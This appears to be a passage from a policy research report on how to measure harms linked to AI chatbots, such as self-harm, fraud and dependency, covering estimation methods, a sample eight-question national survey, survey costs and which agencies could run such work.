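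The method works much better with a news-based list and an official one. In *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017) compared a database compiled by the Guardian newspaper with death certificates for 2015. Of the deaths that met their definition, 599 were only in the newspaper's database, 36 were only in the certificates, and 487 were in both. They estimated that both sources had missed only 44, for a total of 1,166. Assuming a strong dependence between the lists raised the total only to 1,233, because the newspaper had found 93% of the deaths that the certificates identified. They also note that separate news-based databases of these deaths contain nearly identical cases.

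Researchers could do the same for suicides linked to chatbots by comparing news reports with coroners' findings. The estimate would probably be too low because the two sources would not be fully independent. Reporters attend inquests, and a lawsuit can prompt investigators to examine a phone. There would also be far fewer cases than there are killings by police, and a conversation on a locked phone is much easier to overlook.

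### Dividing a count by a reporting rate

If one victim in ten reports a harm, 500 reports imply 5,000 victims. The CDC uses a longer version of this calculation to estimate the number of flu cases in the United States. It starts with confirmed cases in hospitals that serve about 9% of the population, then corrects for untested patients and for tests that missed the virus. It scales the result up to the whole country and multiplies it by the number of illnesses per hospital admission, which an earlier study measured. It then estimates how many people saw a doctor, using a survey that asked people with flu-like symptoms whether they had seen one.

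A health service could estimate self-harm linked to chatbots in a similar way. Suppose emergency department staff ask about chatbots in half of all self-harm cases and record 3,000 chatbot-linked injuries in a year. If a survey finds that a quarter of people with such injuries go to an emergency department, the estimate would be 3,000 / 0.5 / 0.25 = 24,000 injuries. This assumes that the patients asked are typical and answer truthfully.

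The main danger is using a reporting rate that was measured for something else. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) multiplies the $893 million in AI-related losses reported to the FBI's complaint centre by 7.1 to estimate a true cost of $6.3 billion. The multiplier comes from the 2017 survey, in which 14% of fraud victims said they had told the police. But only 1.9% had contacted the FBI's centre, and using that rate would raise the estimate to $47 billion. Neither rate is right for AI fraud in 2025, because a case enters the FBI's total only if the victim both complains and mentions AI.

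Dollar estimates are especially sensitive to assumptions about reporting because people who lose large sums may report much more often. FTC (2025) first estimates that all types of fraud caused $195.9 billion in losses in 2024, assuming that official reports include 2.0% of losses below $1,000 and 6.7% of larger ones. Those rates come from nine cases in which researchers could match companies' customer records with complaints. But none of the nine had an average loss of $10,000 or more, and very large losses make up most of the total. If every loss of $10,000 or more had been reported, the estimate would fall to $31.3 billion.

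Measuring the reporting rate in a survey of the same harm in the same year would be better, but a survey large enough to do this well can usually measure the harm directly. If 250 of 20,000 adults surveyed were fraud victims and five of them had complained to the FBI, the reporting rate would be 2%, with a confidence interval of roughly 1% to 5%. The multiplier could be anything from about 20 to more than 100.

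A reporting rate is more useful between surveys. Once a survey has established the level of a harm, monthly complaints can give an early sign of change at little extra cost. CDC warns that its multipliers may no longer be accurate if people's care-seeking habits have changed. Within weeks, a famous lawsuit over an AI harm could change how many people report it, so researchers would have to update the rate regularly.

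### Comparing answers with chat logs

Researchers who have survey answers and chat logs for the same people can use each to check the other.

A company can link survey answers to its own platform data. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI showed some users an optional 11-question survey, mainly about whether they saw ChatGPT as a tool or a companion. It linked the answers to their accounts and ran automated classifiers over their conversations, which researchers did not read. Outsiders cannot check the classifiers, and the people who answer a pop-up survey may differ from other users.

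Independent researchers can instead ask survey respondents to share their logs. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) did this to study how people use chatbots for subjective personal questions, such as asking one to make a decision for them. Participants first described their own use. When a personal use was among the three most common in their logs, they had ranked it in their bottom three or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for other uses. Across the whole group, having the chatbot make decisions came third in people's own accounts but first in the logs. If people misjudge what they use chatbots for most, they are unlikely to remember a single upsetting reply reliably.

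Here are invented results for 2,000 people who answer a question about the past year and share their logs for the same period:

| | Logs contain encouragement of self-harm | Logs contain none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say a chatbot encouraged it | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Say none did | 8 | 1,952 | 1,960 |
| Total | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |

The share would be 2% based on the survey alone and 1% based on the logs alone, but only 12 people are in both groups. The 28 people who reported encouragement that doesn't appear in their logs may have answered carelessly, used another chatbot, deleted the conversation or defined encouragement more broadly than the researchers do. The eight people whose logs contain encouragement they didn't report may have forgotten it, felt ashamed or not taken the message as encouragement, or the researchers may have misread a role-play. Each explanation calls for a different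 remedy, such as a clearer question, a request for logs from every chatbot the person uses or a better classifier.

If the logs are accurate, the question has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98.6%. Researchers could use these error rates to correct the answers of people who kept their logs private, if both groups make similar mistakes. With only 20 true cases, though, the sensitivity could be anywhere from below 40% to about 80%.

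The weak point is people's willingness to share their logs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* required sharing, which guarantees a log for every participant but leaves out everyone who objects. *The Rise of AI Companions* let people remove sensitive passages first, which is fair to them but might remove the messages that the researchers need. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* offers some reassurance, because established ChatGPT users who agreed to a follow-up donation had used the chatbot about as much as those who did not. The two groups could still have had different kinds of conversations.

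Linked data could also provide the number of people who injure themselves after a bad response, which is missing from the estimate by Mengesha and colleagues, but the sample would have to be very large. If 0.5% of people had injured themselves in the past year, a sample of 2,000 would include about ten of them, and perhaps none who had received a bad response first.

Disagreement between national totals can be informative too. Suppose a survey estimates 5,000 chatbot-linked injuries in each of two years, while the incident databases record five in the first year and ten in the second. Injuries probably became twice as likely to reach the news. If the survey estimate had also doubled, the rise in injuries would probably be real. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they keep the survey and the databases separate, because a combined estimate would rise in both.

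## What would a national survey ask, and what would it cost?

No country appears to run a survey that covers self-harm, fraud and dependency and also asks about chatbots. The design below illustrates how one could work.

About 29,000 people in a large random survey would answer eight extra questions. That sample is large enough to measure a harm that affects 0.5% of people to within about 0.1 percentage points. Researchers would then invite everyone who reported a harm to a 40-minute interview, along with 1,000 randomly chosen people who reported none. They would repeat the survey every year with the same wording.

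Researchers can use the long interview to check the yes answers, and the random group to estimate how many cases the short questions miss. Suppose 5% of the sample (1,450 people) report at least one harm. Each of the 1,000 people in the random group then represents about 28 of the 27,550 who reported none. If the long interviews uncover five hidden cases among the 1,000, the short questions missed about 138 in the whole sample, though the true number could be from 45 to 320. The random group also serves as a comparison group for the people who were harmed.

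A yearly survey of this size would be slow to detect a trend. A rise from 0.5% to 0.6% could easily be chance, because the margin of error on the difference between two years is about 0.14 percentage points. The US crime victimisation survey has the same problem with rare crimes and often has to combine several years of data, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Supporting Statement for National Crime Victimization Survey*.

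### Eight questions

The interviews take place in January and February 2027 and ask about 2026, a period with memorable boundaries that is the same for everyone.

| | Asked of | Question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | During 2026, did you pay, send or invest money because someone lied to you about who they were or what you would get? |
| 2 | Everyone | During 2026, did you repeatedly try to spend less time on an app, website or game, and fail? Which ones? (List includes social media, games, videos and AI chatbots) |
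| 3 | Everyone | During 2026, did you hurt yourself on purpose, whether or not you wanted to die? |
| 4 | Yes to 2 | Did the time you spent on it cause serious problems with your sleep, work, studies or relationships? |
| 5 | Yes to 1 | What helped to persuade you? (A voice you recognised, a live video call, a video of a famous person, written messages, something else) |
| 6 | Yes to 3 | In the week before you last hurt yourself, did you discuss how you felt with any of these? (A friend or relative, a health professional, a helpline, an online group, an AI chatbot, none) |
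| 7 | Everyone | During 2026, how often did you use an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini? |
| 8 | Chatbot users | During 2026, did you tell a chatbot that you were thinking about suicide or hurting yourself? |

The survey first asks about harms, without asking whether AI was to blame. A question like "Has a chatbot ever harmed you?" requires respondents to judge both whether they were harmed and what caused it in a single answer, and their opinion of AI may influence both judgments. The survey also asks about all three harms before asking for details about any of them, to avoid discouraging people from answering yes.

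Question 1 uses "pay" rather than "lose" because some victims get their money back. The Bureau made the same change to its 2017 fraud questions after a member of the public suggested it. Questions 2 and 4 together define dependency as a loss of control that damages daily life. Respondents who name several products answer question 4 for each one. Question 2 covers all kinds of apps, so the results would also show whether chatbots are a bigger problem than games or social media.

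Question 3 leaves out intent, which people may find hard to state in one word. Question 6 asks what happened in a particular week, not what caused the injury. The long interview covers intent and whether the conversation made things better or worse.

Questions 7 and 8 measure exposure whether or not the person came to harm. A man who told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts but did not injure himself would answer yes to question 8 and no to question 3. A woman who injured herself in March and first confided in a chatbot in June would answer yes to both, but she would not choose "AI chatbot" at question 6. Only people who choose it would count as cases of chatbot-linked self-harm.

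### Testing the wording

Researchers test draft questions in cognitive interviews, in which people answer a question, explain it in their own words and describe the event they had in mind. In *Testing Questions to Measure Cybercrimes on Three Supplements*, Cantor, Giambo and colleagues (2026) used such interviews while adapting parts of the US crime survey to cover more online crime. They screened just over 10,000 members of an opt-in panel for each of three crimes to find 25 victims of each to interview.

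About 30% of the panel members who answered the stalking questions met the definition of a stalking victim, compared with about 1% of adults in the official survey. The interviews showed that many had counted telemarketing calls, spam and other nuisances. The questions included instructions not to count these, but some people may not have read the instructions. Cantor and colleagues also found that adjectives describing more serious emotional reactions did not adequately separate victims of online harassment from other people. They recommend asking for a short summary of the most recent incident in several places, and the specimen's long interview would begin with one.

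Respondents could misunderstand each of the eight questions in a different way. At question 1, people may report loans that a cousin never repaid, as many did when the Bureau tested its fraud questions. At question 2, interviewers would check whether "fail" includes people who need the app for work. At question 3, some people might count a piercing or a hangover, while others might leave out an overdose because they think of self-harm as only cutting. Someone who asked a chatbot how to clean a wound would have to decide whether that counted as discussing how they felt. The term "AI chatbot" might make people think of a bank's automated helpdesk or the summary above search results.

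If several participants made the same mistake, researchers would rewrite the question and test it again. They would need to recruit some participants through clinics and victim support groups, because few members of the public have had the relevant experiences. A pilot could then randomly split a larger sample in half and give each half a different version of the question. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) has bought this kind of work in stages. For one round of changes to the Crime Survey for England and Wales, it sought separate bids for cognitive interviews, online screening questions, usability tests and a trial of the whole survey online.

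### Asking about suicide

A trial with 2,342 high school students in New York State, published by Madelyn Gould and colleagues in 2005, found no evidence for the common worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. The researchers randomly assigned classes to a questionnaire with or without questions about suicide, and surveyed the students again two days later. Of the students who had answered the suicide questions, 4.7% reported suicidal thoughts since the first survey, compared with 3.9% of the others, a difference well within chance. Depressed students and those who had previously attempted suicide seemed, if anything, less distressed after being asked.

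The trial is reassuring but cannot rule out a small effect. A rough confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.8 points lower to 2.5 points higher, and two days is a short follow-up. Later meta-analyses also found no increase in risk on average. The evidence supports asking these questions, as long as people who are upset by them can get help.

Surveys already ask minors about difficult subjects. The US crime survey interviews people from the age of 12. The Crime Survey for England and Wales asks 10-to-29-year-olds about gangs and carrying knives, in a section they complete themselves (ONS, 2022). Children under 16 would need a parent's consent as well as their own to take part in the specimen survey. Parents would see the topics beforehand but would never see their child's answers.

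Requiring parents' consent could make a survey underestimate self-harm. Suppose the parents of 70% of children agree, and 1% of those children have injured themselves, compared with 3% of the rest. The true rate is 1.6%, but the survey would find 1%. Researchers could instead inform parents and let them opt out, which would probably include more children, but an ethics committee might reject this for questions about self-harm.

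It is harder to promise confidentiality to a child than to an adult. An interviewer who learns that a 14-year-old plans to kill herself tonight has to act, so the introduction must say that answers stay private unless someone is in immediate danger. That warning will lead some children to withhold answers. The specimen limits this problem by asking about the previous year, so a yes to question 3 is not by itself an emergency. Trained interviewers would ask about current risk in the long interview, with a clinician on call.

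An online questionnaire has no interviewer to notice that someone is crying, so it should include crisis numbers. Everyone should see them, so that a relative who glances at the screen can't infer anything about the person's answers. The questionnaire should also state plainly that nobody will read the answers straight away. The random group also helps protect privacy. Because people who reported no harm receive the same invitation to a long interview, a relative who sees the letter can't tell from it that the recipient injured themselves.

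Legal protection for respondents also matters. In the US crime survey, only sworn Census Bureau employees may see the raw answers. Even the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which pays for the survey, may not see them. Interviewers have a written protocol for distressed respondents, and respondents can refuse any question.

### What an interview costs

Interviewers' time and travel are the most expensive part of a face-to-face survey. The Scottish Government's *Long term survey strategy* cites an estimate by a working group at the UK's Food Standards Agency that replacing home visits with letters asking people to answer online would cut the cost per interview from about £130 to about £30. The estimate was made before the agency's survey moved online, and costs have risen since. One expert told the Scottish researchers that the savings from abandoning home visits are "a bit overplayed", because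 chasing up a random sample takes a lot of work however the survey is conducted.

The budgets of large surveys give a rough check. The US crime survey is expected to cost $55.0 million in the 2026 financial year and to interview 91,312 people twice, which is about $300 per interview. Almost three quarters of the money goes on collecting data in the field. ONS's *Contract for the Provision of Crime Survey for England and Wales (CSEW)* (2025) is worth £40.7 million before tax. It runs from October 2023 to September 2027 (ONS, 2024), so it costs about £10.3 million a year. In its tender, ONS asked for at least 70,000 interviews a year, some of them not face-to-face, which implies a cost of up to £148 per interview.

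The US National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) costs even more. Gilbert reports in *HHS SAMHSA awards $260M National Surveys on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH)* that the survey's contract with the Research Triangle Institute is worth $260 million in total. If that pays for four or five annual surveys of about 67,500 people, each interview costs between $770 and $960.

The next table multiplies these prices by 29,000. The opt-in price is an assumption.

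| Type of survey | Price per interview | 29,000 interviews |
|---|---|---|
| NSDUH | $770–960 | $22–28 million |
| US crime survey | $300 | $8.7 million |
| Crime Survey for England and Wales | £148 | £4.3 million |
| Face-to-face (Food Standards Agency) | £130 | £3.8 million |
| Online, with random invitations by post | £30 | £0.9 million |
| Opt-in panel | £4 | £0.1 million |

These are average prices that include fixed costs such as designing the questionnaire. A smaller survey would spread those costs over fewer people, so the figures for the larger surveys are probably too low for a new survey of 29,000.

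The higher prices partly pay for a higher response rate. The US crime survey's expected response rate is 79%. The UK's technology ministry (DSIT, 2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly selected addresses and received usable answers from 30,698 people, about 21% of the adults living there. At that rate, the specimen survey would require writing to about 79,000 addresses. About one in nine of DSIT's respondents answered on paper, and DSIT left some detailed questions about AI out of the paper questionnaire because they depended on earlier answers. Questions 4 to 6 of the specimen also depend on earlier answers, so they would have the same problem on paper.

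### A budget for the specimen

The main questionnaire is only part of the cost. The table below prices all 2,450 long interviews at £130 each and allows £150,000 for developing the questions. The allowance is roughly three times the £53,000 ONS paid to develop its questions on gangs and knives, but it could be too low, since ONS (2021) paid £386,416 for less than five months of research on redesigning the Crime Survey.

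| First-year cost | Face-to-face | Online, invited by post | Opt-in panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main questionnaire | £3.77 million | £0.87 million | £0.12 million |
| Long interviews | £0.32 million | £0.32 million | £0.88 million |
| Development | £0.15 million | £0.15 million | £0.15 million |
| Total | £4.24 million | £1.34 million | £1.15 million |

The opt-in column assumes that 20% of people report a harm instead of 5%, so researchers have to interview 5,800 people who report one, as well as the random group. The 20% figure is still well below the 30% that Cantor and colleagues found for stalking. Checking the false answers uses up most of the savings, and the sample is still not random. Some of the extra yes answers in Cantor and colleagues' study may be due to careless reading rather than the panel, in which case the postal version would get them too. If 10% of postal respondents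 reported a harm, the long interviews for that version would cost another £190,000.

The totals are only a guide because the prices are uncertain. If an online interview cost between £20 and £50, the postal version would cost £1.0 million to £1.9 million. If a home interview cost between £100 and £200, the face-to-face version would cost £3.4 million to £6.3 million.

Adding the questions to a survey that already has respondents is cheaper. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *2017 National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS) Supplemental Fraud Survey (SFS)* gives a budget of $1.10 million for adding fraud questions to the crime survey for three months. The Bureau expected to interview 79,832 people, at about $14 each. It expected the added questions to take about 5 minutes for most people and 15 for victims. It interviewed 66,229 people, at about $17 each if it kept to the budget.

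Fieldwork accounted for only $394,000 of that budget, about $5 per interview. The rest was mainly for design, programming, data processing and management, which cost about the same whatever the sample size. If a smaller sample had reduced only the fieldwork costs, 29,000 interviews would have cost about $850,000, and the other 51,000 would have added just $250,000. A government that adds the specimen questions to such a survey should therefore ask them of every respondent.

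If prices have risen by a third since 2017, the module would now cost about $1.1 million for 29,000 people, and 2,450 long interviews at $300 each would bring the total to about $1.9 million. The disadvantage is that the people who run the host survey decide how much space the questions get. When the Bureau redesigned the crime survey, it found that adding much on cybercrime to the core questionnaire would overburden respondents, and it preferred occasional supplements.

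Whichever version a government chooses, changing it later is expensive. By March 2024, ONS had spent £24.1 million developing a mainly online replacement for its Labour Force Survey, including more than two years of running the old and new versions side by side.

### Comparing the three sources

An incident database costs much less than a national survey. The AI Incident Database adds about two entries a day. If each took an editor two hours at £40 an hour, editing would cost about £58,000 a year, before software and management. Other people bear much of the burden. Journalists investigate the cases, volunteers submit them without pay, and families may find a relative's death in a permanent public record.

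Companies don't publish what they spend on analysing usage data, but running the classifier may be a small part of it. If 1.5 million conversations averaged 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) and a small model cost $1 per million tokens, one pass over them would cost $4,500. Engineers, clinicians and people who check the results cost far more. A team of five at an assumed $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, about as much as the survey. Users also lose some privacy, because the company analyses intimate conversations that they did not write for researchers. The public sees the results only if and when the company publishes them.

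Surveys also burden respondents, mainly by taking up their time. The specimen survey's 29,000 five-minute questionnaires and 2,450 long interviews would take about 4,000 hours. The Bureau values respondents' time at $36.06 an hour, which puts the total at about $146,000.

| | Incident database | Platform telemetry | Probability survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Harms that someone made public | Messages, conversations or accounts that match a definition | People who say they had an experience |
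| Main bias | Press interest | Classifier errors, and no view of what happens offline | False yes answers and refusals |
| Delay | Days to over a year | Days for the company, indefinite for outsiders | Months to years |
| Yearly cost | Perhaps £60,000 to a few hundred thousand pounds | Unpublished, mostly staff | About £1–2 million online, £3–6 million face-to-face |
| Best use | Discovering new kinds of harm | Detecting sudden changes in rare signs of distress | Estimating how common a harm is in the population |

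The delay between collecting a survey's answers and publishing the results depends largely on the organisation. DSIT finished collecting answers in March 2026 and published the results in July. The Bureau finished its fraud interviews in December 2017, planned a report for late 2018 and published it in April 2021, 40 months after the interviews ended. Chatbots have changed greatly in less time, so survey results about them could be out of date after a delay that long.

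### When a survey isn't worth the money

A survey of 29,000 people finds few cases of a rare harm. The rates below are assumptions, and the last column shows the cost per case, which is the total cost of the postal version (£1.34 million) divided by the number of cases of each harm.

| Harm | Assumed yearly rate | Expected cases | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot dependency | 1% | 290 | £4,600 |
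| Fraud using fabricated voices or video | 0.25% | 73 | £18,000 |
| Self-harm after discussing feelings with a chatbot | 0.025% | 7 | £185,000 |
| Suicide attempt caused by a chatbot | 0.001% | 0.3 | £4.6 million |

The specimen survey would be good value for measuring dependency and reasonable value for fraud. For chatbot-linked self-harm, seven cases would put the rate between 0.01% and 0.05%. That would refute a claim that 1% of adults are affected, but it would not show whether the problem had doubled. A large survey of teenagers, who attempt suicide more often, or routine questions in emergency departments would find more cases for the same money. A survey is useless for measuring deaths, and the money would be better spent on thoroughly examining a random sample of suicides.

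Cantor and colleagues applied similar reasoning to online extortion. The available estimates were all well below 1%, and one was about 0.1%. They advised against adding it to the crime survey until further research showed how often it happens to private individuals.

A government could also start by adding only questions 7 and 8 to an existing survey for one year. If only 0.1% of adults had told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, a national survey of the resulting injuries would waste money. If 5% had, the full survey would be easier to justify, and researchers would know how many cases to expect before they paid for it.

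## Who could run the surveys?

The US government has already drafted survey questions about chatbots and suicide. The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the CDC's statistics agency, has a Rapid Surveys System that puts new questions to commercial panels whose members are recruited at random. NCHS's *Rapid Surveys System Round 8 Questionnaire* includes questions from the CDC's injury centre on whether people use a chatbot or AI companion, whether they use it for emotional support and for how long, and whether they have used one while having suicidal thoughts.

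The questionnaire also has questions on suicide attempts, from the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the US mental health agency. Together, the two sets of questions could show what share of people who attempted suicide had used a chatbot while suicidal. The estimate would be rough, because about 0.9% of American adults attempt suicide in a year, so a panel survey of 5,000 adults would include only around 45 people who had. If five of them had used a chatbot while suicidal, the share would be 11%, with a confidence interval from roughly 4% to 24%.

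### What each body could offer

Most government household surveys are voluntary, but the agencies that run them can offer stronger legal confidentiality than a polling company can. In the United States, an official who reveals answers given to a statistical agency in confidence can go to prison. Regulators have the legal power to demand information from companies.

Statistics offices also have the best address lists and, in most rich countries, some legal independence from ministers. Polling organisations are faster. Pew collected the answers to its February 2026 survey on chatbots in a week, while the Bureau of Justice Statistics took 40 months to publish its fraud results.

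| Body | What a harm survey could build on | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UK Office for National Statistics | The Crime Survey for England and Wales, which already measures fraud | Slow and expensive to redesign |
| NHS England | The Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey, which already covers self-harm | The last four rounds began in 2000, 2007, 2014 and 2023 |
| US Bureau of Justice Statistics | Tested fraud questions and a very large crime survey | Slow publication, and now fewer staff |
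| UK AI Security Institute | Its survey of 2,028 people on emotional uses of AI | Part of the ministry that promotes the AI industry |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Technical work with AI companies | No household survey of its own |
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Regular research on people's experiences online | Can demand data only from services that the law covers |
| eSafety Commissioner, Australia | Large surveys, and legal notices to companion chatbot companies | Its adult survey used opt-in panels |
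| US Federal Trade Commission | Its fraud surveys, and orders to seven chatbot companies in 2025 | The orders cover company practices, not harm in the population |
| Pew, RAND, NORC and NatCen | Experience with randomly recruited panels | Samples too small for rare harms |

Health and statistics agencies are the best choice for the main survey, because the other candidates lack either the sample size or the legal protection for respondents. AI institutes could help write the questions, for example by keeping the list of products up to date and identifying apps that contain a chatbot users may not recognise as one.

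No existing survey suits all three harms. Fraud fits best in a crime survey, self-harm in a mental health survey, and dependency in either a mental health or a general health survey. If each survey included the same questions about chatbot use, researchers could compare the results. But they couldn't tell how many fraud victims had also harmed themselves, as they could with a single survey.

### Two American surveys with room for new questions

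SAMHSA's National Survey on Drug Use and Health is the strongest American candidate for measuring self-harm. In 2025 SAMHSA began asking 12-to-17-year-olds about self-harm without suicidal intent. SAMHSA (2026) reports that 11.2% had harmed themselves in this way in the past year, 2.9% were unsure, and 5.6% did not want to say. If everyone in the last two groups had harmed themselves, the share would be 19.7%.

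The survey had more than 60,000 respondents. If a quarter of them were adolescents, about 1,700 would have reported self-harm. The survey could include a follow-up question on whether they had discussed their feelings with a chatbot beforehand. If 5% said yes, it would find about 85 cases, compared with the seven that the specimen survey of 29,000 people might find.

The National Health Interview Survey, which NCHS has run since 1957, is being redesigned, partly because costs are rising and households are getting harder to reach, according to CDC's *2028 NHIS Questionnaire Redesign*. Under the plan described in CDC's *Redesigned National Health Interview Survey (NHIS) 2028 Adult Questionnaire Draft* (2026), households will first be able to answer online or on paper, and interviewers will then visit some of those that don't respond. People may be more willing to admit to dependency or self-harm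 when no interviewer is listening. In August 2026, CDC gave the public 60 days to comment on its plans, and people could use their comments to propose questions about chatbots.

### What the cuts did

Both surveys have lost staff. Jennifer Hoenig, who led the drug and health survey, and a 16-person team lost their jobs on 1 April 2025, according to NPR's *Trump and RFK Jr. fired the team* (2025). They were among 10,000 people the health department dismissed, and another 10,000 took buyouts or early retirement. AAPOR's *Statement on the Dismantling of Essential Federal Health Surveys and Data Collection* (2025), a protest by professional organisations, calls the survey irreplaceable. SAMHSA shrank from about 900 employees to about 400 during the year, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *Staff and funding cuts gut SAMHSA*.

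The survey survived because a contractor kept doing the interviews. SAMHSA published the 2025 results in July 2026, earlier in the year than ever. But Filter's *SAMHSA Reframes National Drug Use Survey, Leaves Fentanyl Problem Intact* reports 60,447 completed interviews, down from around 70,000 in recent years, which widens the margins of error by about 8%. The cuts may not have caused the drop, since people have become less willing to answer government surveys in general.

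In October 2025, a mass firing removed much of the CDC's injury centre, the source of the chatbot questions. Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025) reports that the CDC had lost about a quarter of its employees that year, although the government reversed more than half of the October dismissals across the health agencies. Axios' *HHS recalls laid-off health statistics staff* (2025) reports that NCHS employees who planned a major nutrition survey lost their jobs and got them back within about a week.

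Most results still came out. *The Landscape of Major Federal Health Survey Data Releases in 2025* (Stewart, 2025) found that the National Health Interview Survey published its annual figures on time but was replacing quarterly estimates with half-yearly ones. The CDC suspended data collection for a survey of new mothers. Stewart warns that the full effects of the cuts might take a year or more to appear, because agencies usually publish data the year after they collect it.

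By mid-2026 the losses had slowed but not reversed. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) reports that NCHS had 368 staff, down from 451 in the 2024 financial year. The Bureau of Justice Statistics had lost 14% of its staff, and its budget was 6% smaller in 2026 than in 2025. The Census Bureau, whose interviewers work on both the crime survey and the National Health Interview Survey, had lost 13% to 19% of its staff, depending on how one counts. The education statistics agency had shrunk from about 100 people to 12, and its inactive projects include those on school crime and safety, which could have included questions about deepfakes of pupils.

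The cuts probably threaten new questions more than existing surveys. A contractor can repeat last year's questionnaire, but someone has to write and test questions about chatbots, persuade the agency to include them and check the results. SAMHSA added new self-harm questions for 2025, but interviewing began before the April dismissals, so they are not evidence that the agency can still develop new questions.

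### What researchers and lawmakers have proposed

Most proposals so far are for incident reports or company data, not for surveys.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) is the US government's most detailed account of how to monitor AI after its release. Rao, Keller and colleagues, who wrote it, work or used to work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The centre reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants repeatedly asked for guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

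The report divides monitoring into six categories, from security to "large-scale impacts", but covers only the AI system and whatever interacts with it directly. It explicitly excludes "societal indicators", so it does not propose a population survey. It does record a participant's complaint that incidents are "so dependent on news coverage", and it lists "Who is responsible for monitoring?" as an open question. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it came out.

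The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) comes closer to asking for prevalence data. It notes that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases "rather than systematic measurement or population-level studies". It also says that independent researchers can't evaluate how chatbots affect users because they have limited access to real conversations. Yet to address the missing data on fake content, it proposes more ways to detect and report incidents. That would help with fraud and blackmail that victims are willing to report, but it also says that embarrassment keeps many victims silent.

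The United Nations' scientific panel on AI says in its *Preliminary Report* (2026) that the evidence on how AI affects individuals consists of "snapshots", such as engagement figures and case studies, which do not show how effects build up over time. The panel does not propose a survey to fill this gap, although it may publish a separate brief on AI and child safety.

American states have mostly regulated chatbots without measuring the harm first. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in over 30 states that year. Sixteen states had passed legislation by the end of July. JCOTS recommends requiring companies to be transparent, partly to build up evidence, and reviewing the effects of any new law. The review would need figures from before the law took effect, and company reports that begin with the law can't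 include them.

Researchers have also asked for company data more often than for surveys. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026), the Stanford psychiatrist Eric Lin welcomes Washington State's new chatbot law but wishes companies would share more data so that lawmakers could make better decisions.

The SAFE BOTS Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in December 2025, would require the National Institutes of Health to study chatbots and minors' mental health for four years. The study would give a national prevalence figure only if the researchers chose the children at random.

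### Who pays, and who controls the results

In December 2025, OpenAI offered up to $2 million in grants for research on AI and mental health, roughly the cost of running the online specimen survey for one year. Company money can pay for good research, but a company that chooses which projects to fund can avoid the most awkward questions and stop paying after an unfavorable result. Readers may also distrust a low estimate from company-funded research, even if it is correct.

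A levy would be better, because companies can't withdraw from it. Ofcom already charges fees to large online services to pay for regulating them. If ten AI companies shared the cost of the online survey equally, each would pay about £134,000 a year. The money should go to a statistics agency or research council, which would choose the researchers. A committee without company employees would approve the questions, and the companies would see the results on the same day as everyone else.

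The researchers should publish their questions, case definitions and planned calculations before the first interview. Otherwise, they could choose a definition after seeing which number it produced.

Publishing the individual answers without names, known as public microdata, would let others check the result. They could see, for instance, whether the people who reported encouragement to self-harm had also said yes to everything else. But someone could recognise a 15-year-old from a small town who had attempted suicide. Agencies can reduce this risk by removing details or by making small random changes to the data. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department prohibited the second method at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, according to Pierson and colleagues. Removing details is especially damaging for rare harms, because a table with seven cases contains little information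 to begin with. For these harms, supervised access in a secure facility would be safer than a public file.

Government surveys also need protection from governments, which may not welcome figures that undercut their plans to promote or restrict AI. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* describes the agency's statistics centre as a Recognized Statistical Unit. Under federal rules, the parent department must let such units set their own quality standards and decide whether their results are fit to publish. Pierson and colleagues argue that the Commerce Department's order appears to undermine the same rules. They also report a White House proposal to move NCHS out of the CDC and into a new Office of Strategy in the health department.

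### Should AI companies take part?

The best argument for involving companies is that they can find people who show rare problems, such as signs of suicidal planning. Even a random survey of 29,000 adults would include only a few of them. OpenAI could invite thousands of them within days and, with their consent, link their answers to their conversations. It could also repeat the survey soon after releasing a new model.

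However, a company's user list leaves out people who have died or closed their accounts, and outsiders can't easily check whether the company has removed anyone else. An invitation sent only to suicidal users would reveal something private to anyone who saw their phone. A participant in NIST's workshops also warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, which would exaggerate the harm.

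A reasonable compromise is for the company to send invitations to a random sample of all its users, plus extra invitations to heavy users, while an independent organisation collects the answers. An auditor would check how the company drew the sample. The company would supply account data only for people who agreed, and would never see the answers. A household survey would still be necessary to reach fraud victims who have never used a chatbot.

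### Comparing countries

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them. That is an average of about 35 victims per country, too few to rank the countries reliably.

International organisations already run larger surveys. The Health Behaviour in School-aged Children study, a collaboration with the World Health Organization, covered nearly 280,000 adolescents in 44 countries in its 2021–22 round and included a scale of problematic social media use. It could add one for chatbots, but it takes place only every four years. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, coordinates an annual survey of how people use technology, which now includes questions about generative AI. The main obstacle to adding more is that governments have to agree on new questions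 well in advance, and they may not want questions about self-harm in a survey about the internet. UNICEF has experience with sensitive interviews in poorer countries, but its sample of about 1,000 children per country is small. The OECD could agree definitions with its members, but would need national agencies to do the interviewing.

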